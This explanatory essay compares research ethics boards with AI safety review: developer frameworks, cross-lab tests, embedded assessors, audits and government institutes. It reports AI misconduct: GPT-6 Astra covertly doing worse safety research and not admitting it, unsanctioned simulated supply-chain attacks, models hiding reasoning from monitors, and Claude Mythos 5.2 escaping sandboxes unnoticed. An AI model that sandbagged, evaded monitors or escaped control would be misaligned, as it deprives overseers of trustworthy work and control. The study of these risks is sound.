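Companies running drug trials increasingly choose independent boards. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that they reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, although they made up only 2 percent of American boards. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 percent of the independent boards' share, or 44 percent of the total (0.48 × 0.92). The figures come from forms that companies submit voluntarily, and the pandemic may have reduced the universities' share in 2020 and 2021.

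Independent boards are attractive partly because they are fast. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards often meet several times a week and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs.

Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that the emphasis on profit or speed might make boards with private equity investors less attentive to harm. Three said for-profit boards in particular might be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client.

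In reply, independent boards told GAO that members may not own shares in the company, that staff who bring in business may not sit on the board or attend its meetings, and that investors can't see the protocols. Boards at universities and hospitals face a similar problem because their institutions want research funding. Four of the five that GAO interviewed bar officials responsible for attracting that funding from serving as members.

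These rules make it harder for a salesperson to pressure a board member about a particular study. They do less to reduce the general pressure on the company to approve studies, since it would lose clients if its boards became known for refusing them. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

Inspections don't settle the question either. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA reached its most serious finding in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent of all its board inspections. But the most common problems in its warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence that a board approved dangerous studies. A later FDA review also found that independent boards made up less than 5 percent of the boards the agency selected for inspection, although they reviewed about half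 of the research it regulates. According to GAO, the FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

Senator Warren's office (2023) said that the private equity takeover of review boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO's evidence for this comes mostly from interviews, and one of its experts said that boards backed by private equity had well-trained staff. Neither GAO nor the agencies it audited had measured whether participants were safer under one type of board than another.

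Market concentration has drawbacks even if both companies do careful work. Boards within one company probably share training, templates and past decisions, so a vote among three of them would be less useful than a vote among three unrelated boards. The FDA would also find it harder to suspend a company that reviews perhaps a fifth of the country's drug research than it did to restrict Coast.

### Leaving it to the others

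All these calculations assume that a reviewer is equally careful however many others there are. In 2010 Jerry Menikoff, who directed the HHS office that oversees review boards, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this assumption fails, because when many local boards review the same study, each can leave the work to the others. Hahn and colleagues describe this as an ethical objection to repeated review as well as a practical one, because it may expose participants to undue risks. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials also quotes Menikoff as writing that the duplicate reviews bring "relatively few benefits".

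How much harm this does depends on the voting rule. If all five reviewers had to approve a project, each could miss 60 percent of harmful projects and the group would still approve only 8 percent of them (0.6⁵), fewer than one careful reviewer would. This holds only if their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if they rely on one another.

Local boards have no such margin, because each hospital's patients depend on that hospital's board. If relying on others raises every board's error rate from 10 to 15 percent, a harmful trial will run at an average of 1.5 of the ten hospitals instead of one. The ten boards would then protect patients worse, on average, than a single board with a 10 percent error rate.

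There is little direct evidence that boards behave this way. In the two studies that went through 35 boards, far fewer boards wanted changes to the protocol than to the consent documents. This could happen because boards left the science to others, or because careful boards were reviewing sound protocols. Researchers could test these explanations by giving a flawed protocol to many boards, telling half that they are the only reviewer and half that 40 boards are reviewing it, and comparing how many flaws each group finds.

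Moving to a single board would not end the problem, because different kinds of reviewers can also rely on one another. In GAO's test, Coast relied on an FDA clearance that didn't exist. Staff at one of the boards that rejected the device said the company had seemed credible because its website displayed an assurance number from HHS. Institutions need this number before they can receive federal money for research on people, but HHS had issued it without checking whether the information in the application was true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials told Kutz's team that anyone who lied would probably get caught later, when applying for the money. HHS has since added a notice to its website that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

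## Safety review inside AI developers

When a company trains an advanced AI model, its own staff design most of the safety tests, run them, and advise the executives who decide whether to release the model. This resembles local review of research, but some of the differences affect which lessons from research committees apply to AI.

### What corresponds to what

An AI developer's safety team plays the role of an IRB, reviewing a model and its planned safeguards instead of a research protocol. Each leading developer also has a safety framework, a set of written rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. A framework serves some of the same purposes as the Common Rule, but each company writes its own and can change it.

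AI developers review different models, whereas hospitals in a multisite study all review one protocol. A developer's bad decision can harm anyone, including people who have never used its product. A hospital board can protect its patients by rejecting a trial that another board approved, but even a careful developer can't protect its users from another developer's model. The least cautious developer may therefore determine the risk for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

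A developer's local knowledge is different too. Its staff know how they trained a model and how it has misbehaved, but they have no special knowledge of the people it might harm.

IRBs also have more power than most AI safety teams. Hospital officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has rejected, whereas a developer's reviewers usually make a recommendation and an executive decides.

Two developers can reach different decisions without being inconsistent, because their models differ. A fairer test of consistency would apply a single standard to several developers' models, or have several reviewers judge the same model.

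METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has combined elements of local and centralized review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside each company would act against its wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

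METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, nearly all the boards that reviewed the veterans' survey allowed it, but they disagreed about which category it belonged in. One comparison can't show how often inside and outside reviewers disagree, and METR had read Anthropic's reasoning before reaching its own view. A stricter test of agreement would withhold the company's conclusion from the second reviewer.

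### From test results to a release

The companies revise their frameworks often. The 2025 versions show how a release decision works. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a new model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff test whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI development itself. Automated tests come first, followed by slower ones, such as trials with human experts, if the results are worrying.
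2. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability.
3. If it has reached High, the company needs adequate safeguards before release. If it has reached Critical, it needs them during development as well. The group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.
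5. The company publishes a summary of the tests in a "system card" when it releases the model.

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who had to inform the board. Google DeepMind's framework relies on early warning tests, meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model reaches one, staff have to write a safety case and submit it to a corporate governance body for approval. A safety case is a structured argument that release would be acceptably safe.

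Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models and safeguards together. Its own staff review these too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review of one report and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also asked the company more than two dozen questions and received answers.

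Releasing a model is the last of several decisions a developer makes about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company tries to contain the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Once employees start using the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors what it does. At external deployment, the company adds protection against misuse by the public.

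A model can do damage before anyone outside the developer has heard of it. OpenAI's autonomous systems recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the fault behind the attack, because the fault arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives other reasons for looking earlier. For example, a misaligned model that only employees can access could tamper with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and nobody can learn that by testing the model.

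### One risk, three thresholds

All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons. The table paraphrases the lower threshold in each company's 2025 framework.

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much the model has to help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
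| Anthropic ("CBRN-3") | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and in deploying it |
| Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift 1") | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help, in set scenarios, to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

A model that can teach a biology graduate to grow a known pathogen but can't help spread it seems to cross OpenAI's threshold, which is about creating the threat. It may not cross Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment. Whether it crosses Google DeepMind's depends on the scenarios and on how likely the graduate was to succeed without the model. OpenAI measures improvement against a fixed 2021 baseline, so a new model still counts as a large improvement even if other AI models already give the same help and it adds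 little to the danger.

"Meaningful", "significant" and "severe" leave as much room for interpretation as "minimal risk" does in research on children. So far the wording may have mattered less than the companies' caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards for this threshold because it could not rule out the danger, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI, which has different rules, did much the same with ChatGPT agent that July.

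A simple experiment could show how much the wording matters. Someone could give reviewers at all three companies the same test results and ask them whether the model crosses their own company's threshold, then whether it crosses the other two. If the groups disagreed about the same threshold, the problem would be the reviewers' judgement or vague wording, and a shared rule alone would not fix it.

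### When two developers tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. Both switched off some of the usual safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, no model was egregiously misaligned, but models from both companies did worrying things in simulated situations.

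Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. It was more concerned about three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, than about comparable Claude models, especially because the OpenAI models were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests.

OpenAI's report on Claude was also mixed. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions, which limited their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

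In Anthropic's tests, a rival's model did better than one of Anthropic's best, so the tests don't show the harshness towards outsiders' work that the American animal committees did. The choice of test also matters a great deal, since a company that tested only jailbreaks would have formed a different impression of Claude from one that tested only conflicting instructions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that such scenarios can vary in so many ways that no single team could explore all the useful ones.

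The exercise has limits as a model for review. The companies were testing models already in use, so neither had to tell the other to delay a launch. Both also knew they were about to publish findings about each other's models, which could make them more careful or make them go easy on each other. Neither saw much of how the other had trained its models, which is the main thing inside reviewers know and outsiders don't.

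### What insiders can see

Inside reviewers can examine unfinished versions of a model, search its training data and ask engineers why they made a particular change. They can start as soon as something looks wrong, without negotiating a contract. They can also work with details that would help a competitor or a criminal if made public.

Some tests also need equipment that outsiders rarely have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn how much harm someone could do by retraining the public version. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major labs could run such an experiment, so the company asked outsiders to criticise its method instead. OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions, recorded which ones, and gave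 reasons for rejecting the others.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fault of the kind insiders can find. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for some safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capability research, and it did not admit to doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

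An outsider with access to the finished model could have run the matched tasks, but would have needed a reason to think of them. OpenAI's staff had that reason because they used the model every day. They could also trace the gap back through training, which would have been impossible with only the finished model, and see that it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

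This case also counts against internal review. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause. It published the result voluntarily, so the case doesn't show how many faults other companies have found and not disclosed, or never looked for.

### Commercial pressure and the power to overrule

A university loses a grant if its IRB rejects a study, while an AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. The people who review the model also often own shares in the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The rule is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if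 a rival has already released something as dangerous, but it allows a competitor's poor safeguards to lower OpenAI's own standard.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Someone in that job would know how OpenAI turned test results into public statements, so his complaint deserves more weight than an outsider's. But it is one person's judgement, and it does not identify a model that OpenAI should have held back.

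Neither the resignation nor the covert underperformance report shows whether OpenAI's internal review works, because a company can have both skilled researchers who find and publish an embarrassing fault and managers who don't listen to them. But in both cases, the public depended on someone inside the company choosing to speak.

### An auditor who answers to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that developers have an internal audit team to check whether their risk management works. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors, so that bad news could reach the board without going through executives. Most listed companies already organise their risk management in a similar way, using the Three Lines Model.

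Suppose a developer is building a coding agent. The product team is the first line and is responsible for the agent's risks. A safety team, the second line, tests the agent, sets up monitoring and challenges the product team's decisions. Internal audit, the third line, might check whether the monitoring covers every computer the agent runs on, whether anyone reads the alerts, and whether the product team added the safeguards it promised before launch. It would then tell the board what it found. Outside auditors and regulators provide a further check.

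Without internal audit, the third line, the board learns about risk mainly from the executives it is supposed to supervise. Schuett argues that internal audit would give directors a more accurate picture, find practices that don't work, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. It might have been useful with OpenAI's monitors, because an auditor could plant 50 examples of bad work and count how many the monitors catch without knowing why a model is underperforming.

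Schuett also notes that internal audit slows things down, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality is limited by the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. An auditor trained in finance might accept a worthless test of deception because the paperwork was complete. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

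Internal auditors would still be employees. They could tell the board that executives had ignored the safety team, but if the board did nothing, the public might never hear about it.

### Outsiders with desks inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. Evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded assessors. Amodei compared them to supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

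In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they have company equipment and workspace.

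In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, and asking whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives it six people and four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
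- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this role looks a lot like contract work.

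The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
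| Other limits on publishing | No veto over reports | Nothing learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether the company removed anything, and whether it mattered | How removals and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the limits mattered |

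Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

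The restrictions on conversation may be the most serious. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a dangerous result is unlikely to say so if the company has to be involved. Medical centres sometimes telephoned a single IRB to warn it about an investigator, but they probably wouldn't have if the investigator had to join the call. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't pre-approved, but the assessors first have to know whom to ask for.

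The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also awkward, because the danger from models that only employees use is one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. The Safety and Security Committee will get its unredacted report, so the directors will know what Transluce finds even if the public does not. By informing the directors, Transluce will do part of the job that Schuett wants internal auditors to do.

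### More access means more to remove

In 2025 OpenAI reviewed and approved its outside testers' publications, and its contracts treated anything they discovered by using an unreleased model as the company's confidential information. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's October review of one section of its August Risk Report. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing.

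Some evidence has stayed private despite the loss of the veto. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

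Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's written report, so the company had little to remove. The later team saw much more, and much of it was secret. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, since a review may have few redactions because its evaluators saw little sensitive material.

METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the removed evidence, because nobody outside can check it. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

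*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI auditors lack the kind of recognised standard that accountants use to check a company's books. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't develop the missing methods. This is a strong argument for publishing more, though it doesn't show that embedded assessors are useless in the meantime. METR's report did reach the public in some form. According to NPR, its finding that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation.

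### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

The developers choose their own assessors. Anthropic picked METR and is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI picked its four assessors and must approve each Transluce employee who will work on site, which lets it screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company that approves its own assessors can also keep out someone who asks difficult questions. IRB members face a milder version of this problem, since their institution appoints them.

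OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all its outside testers payment that did not depend on their results, and some declined it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they are evaluating. Refusing fees removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator whose reputation depends on access still has a reason not to upset the company that grants it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

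*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

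METR said that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence that these ties don't keep it quiet. But it agreed with Anthropic on the main question, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and the company disagrees. The third objection is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, whose powers come from law, but METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. It can embarrass the company by publishing, and Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement, but METR can't order it to stop a release.

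*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers have long worked this way, because announcing a flaw before anyone can repair it helps attackers. The delay is easier to justify for a security flaw than for a finding that the company's managers ignored a warning.

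### Private auditors and levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose developing these separate deals into an auditing profession. Private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, would have secure access to a developer's confidential information. They would check its safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models that only employees use, how well it protects its models from theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

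Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all advanced developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
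| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help readers interpret a reassuring report, because "We found no serious problem" means little if the auditor saw only what the company chose to show it. METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving from the first level towards the second, because the team can look for information itself. Transluce's pilot is closer to the first, since OpenAI selects most of the material.

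Models change quickly, so an audit can go out of date within days or weeks, and a yearly check like an IRB's would be far too slow. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, if an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would end when the company connected it.

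To stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, the proposal calls for standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. It also recommends urgent work on alternatives to developers paying for their own audits. A separate nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of American public companies, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards.

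Most of this does not exist yet. The paper's contributors hope that insurers and government purchasers will create demand by requiring audits, but a developer that can sell its models without an audit has limited reason to pay for one. Several contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in the idea. They may still be right about the need, and few other people have tried to evaluate these companies from the inside. They acknowledge the main technical gap, which is that AAL-4 is not yet feasible. Until it is, an auditor who finds no problems can't rule out that the company hid some.

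## Government institutes as shared reviewers of AI

A testing institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It examines several developers' models from the outside, whereas an embedded assessor works inside one developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists such institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. They are the closest thing AI has to a single review board, since one group of experts examines work from many organisations, but most of them can't approve or reject anything.

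### From agreement to report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its release in 2026. Britain has no law that makes developers hand over their models, so this kind of testing starts with an agreement. American testing is also voluntary. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The developer and the institute have to settle what the institute will see, when, and what it may publish.

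The developer then gives the institute access to the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers block unsanctioned hacking, so turning them off shows what the model would attempt without them.

AISI tested whether Astra would attack real systems when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, as models from several companies had recently done. It used Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the whole exercise, so Astra's attacks could not reach a real computer. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. A simulation can't show how often Astra would do this in real work, but the comparison with the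 earlier models is still a useful warning.

The institute reports to the developer and sometimes to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and monitorability (how easily a monitor can catch it misbehaving). On 28 September, AISI published its own account of the simulated attacks.

The developer then decides what to do about the findings. Companies work with AISI to strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But OpenAI was free to release Astra whatever AISI found, whereas a hospital can't start a trial that its IRB has rejected.

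### Three bodies with different powers

The British and American institutes began in the same month, and neither has real legal powers. The European one has such powers but does less of the testing itself.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | November 2023 | November 2023, under another name | 2024 |
| Part of | Science department | Commerce Department | European Commission |
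| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, and since June 2026 an executive order on voluntary tests | The AI Act |
| Main scope | Hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, alignment, monitoring | Hacking, biological and nuclear weapons, security of Chinese models | Whether developers of general-purpose models obey the Act |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very few | More than 125 in 2025, many of them on other work |
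| Power over a release | None | None | No approval in advance, but can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. CAISI was originally the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to CyberScoop, CAISI worked informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could hack or help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

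The EU's AI Act leaves most testing to the developers. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer of such a model must evaluate it and reduce serious risks. The AI Office checks that developers comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles the FDA's supervision of review boards more than it resembles single review, because the local reviewer makes the decision and a central inspector can punish a bad one. The powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

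### What the British tests have found

AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years. Its testers regularly look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. Several hours is a large improvement but would not much hinder a determined attacker, who could then share the method with others.

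AI models seem to be getting harder to monitor. Developers often use one model to watch another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down. In May 2026 AISI warned that this might become harder, and it then tracked the problem in the models it tested before release. It published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

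AISI first measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working, because a monitor can only read reasoning that is written down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can hide content when told to, but not how often they hide it in ordinary use.

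In a third experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. No earlier model had reached 15 percent. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

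AISI's 45 percent figure comes from testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to take part. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all its runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45). An earlier model that never refused and escaped 14 percent of the time would have got out almost as often. The test is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is better at escaping when it tries, which matters if someone finds a way to stop it refusing, but not that it is three times as likely to escape.

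A developer sees trends like these mainly in its own models, so a shared body is well placed to compare models across companies. But AISI has not disclosed who made DERWENT. Anonymity may be necessary to get access to unreleased models, but customers choosing between models can't use the result.

### When several institutes test one model

Researchers measured disagreement among ethics committees by sending the same proposal to many of them. The closest equivalent in AI is a series of joint exercises by an international network of testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

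In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They looked at its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. According to the American government's summary, small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results.

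Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts in a test can significantly change a model's score. If one institute asks a model for only the letter of the right answer and another lets it reason first, the second will probably record a higher score, although neither institute has made a mistake.

Disagreement of this kind should be easier to fix than disagreement between ethics committees, because institutes can run the same code. In June 2026 AISI released parts of the software behind its evaluations, which will help. But institutes with identical tests will also miss the same dangers, just as five reviewers with the same training would. They could avoid this by running one common test, to check that they get the same answer, and then whatever further tests each thinks best.

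*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* is the network's account of the second exercise, held in February 2025. Teams from countries including Singapore, Japan, France and Kenya tested two downloadable models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as violent crime and privacy, and both people and AI models graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

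The testing method could explain some of that variation. A model might appear to give more harmful answers in Telugu because its safeguards are weaker in that language, because the translators phrased the requests differently, or because the grader understood the answers less well. The teams found that AI graders were more reliable in some languages than in others, and they recommended translations that suit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders. Local knowledge therefore matters in AI testing too, but testers need to know about the users, and a developer in San Francisco has no particular advantage in judging an answer in Kiswahili.

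A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. The countries they named did not include the US, although it had helped lead the first exercise.

The institutes did not have to decide in any of the exercises whether a model was safe enough to release, so there is no pairwise disagreement figure to compare with the 41 percent for the neonatal trial. Two institutes could record the same score and still disagree about whether it was acceptable.

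### The American institute in 2026

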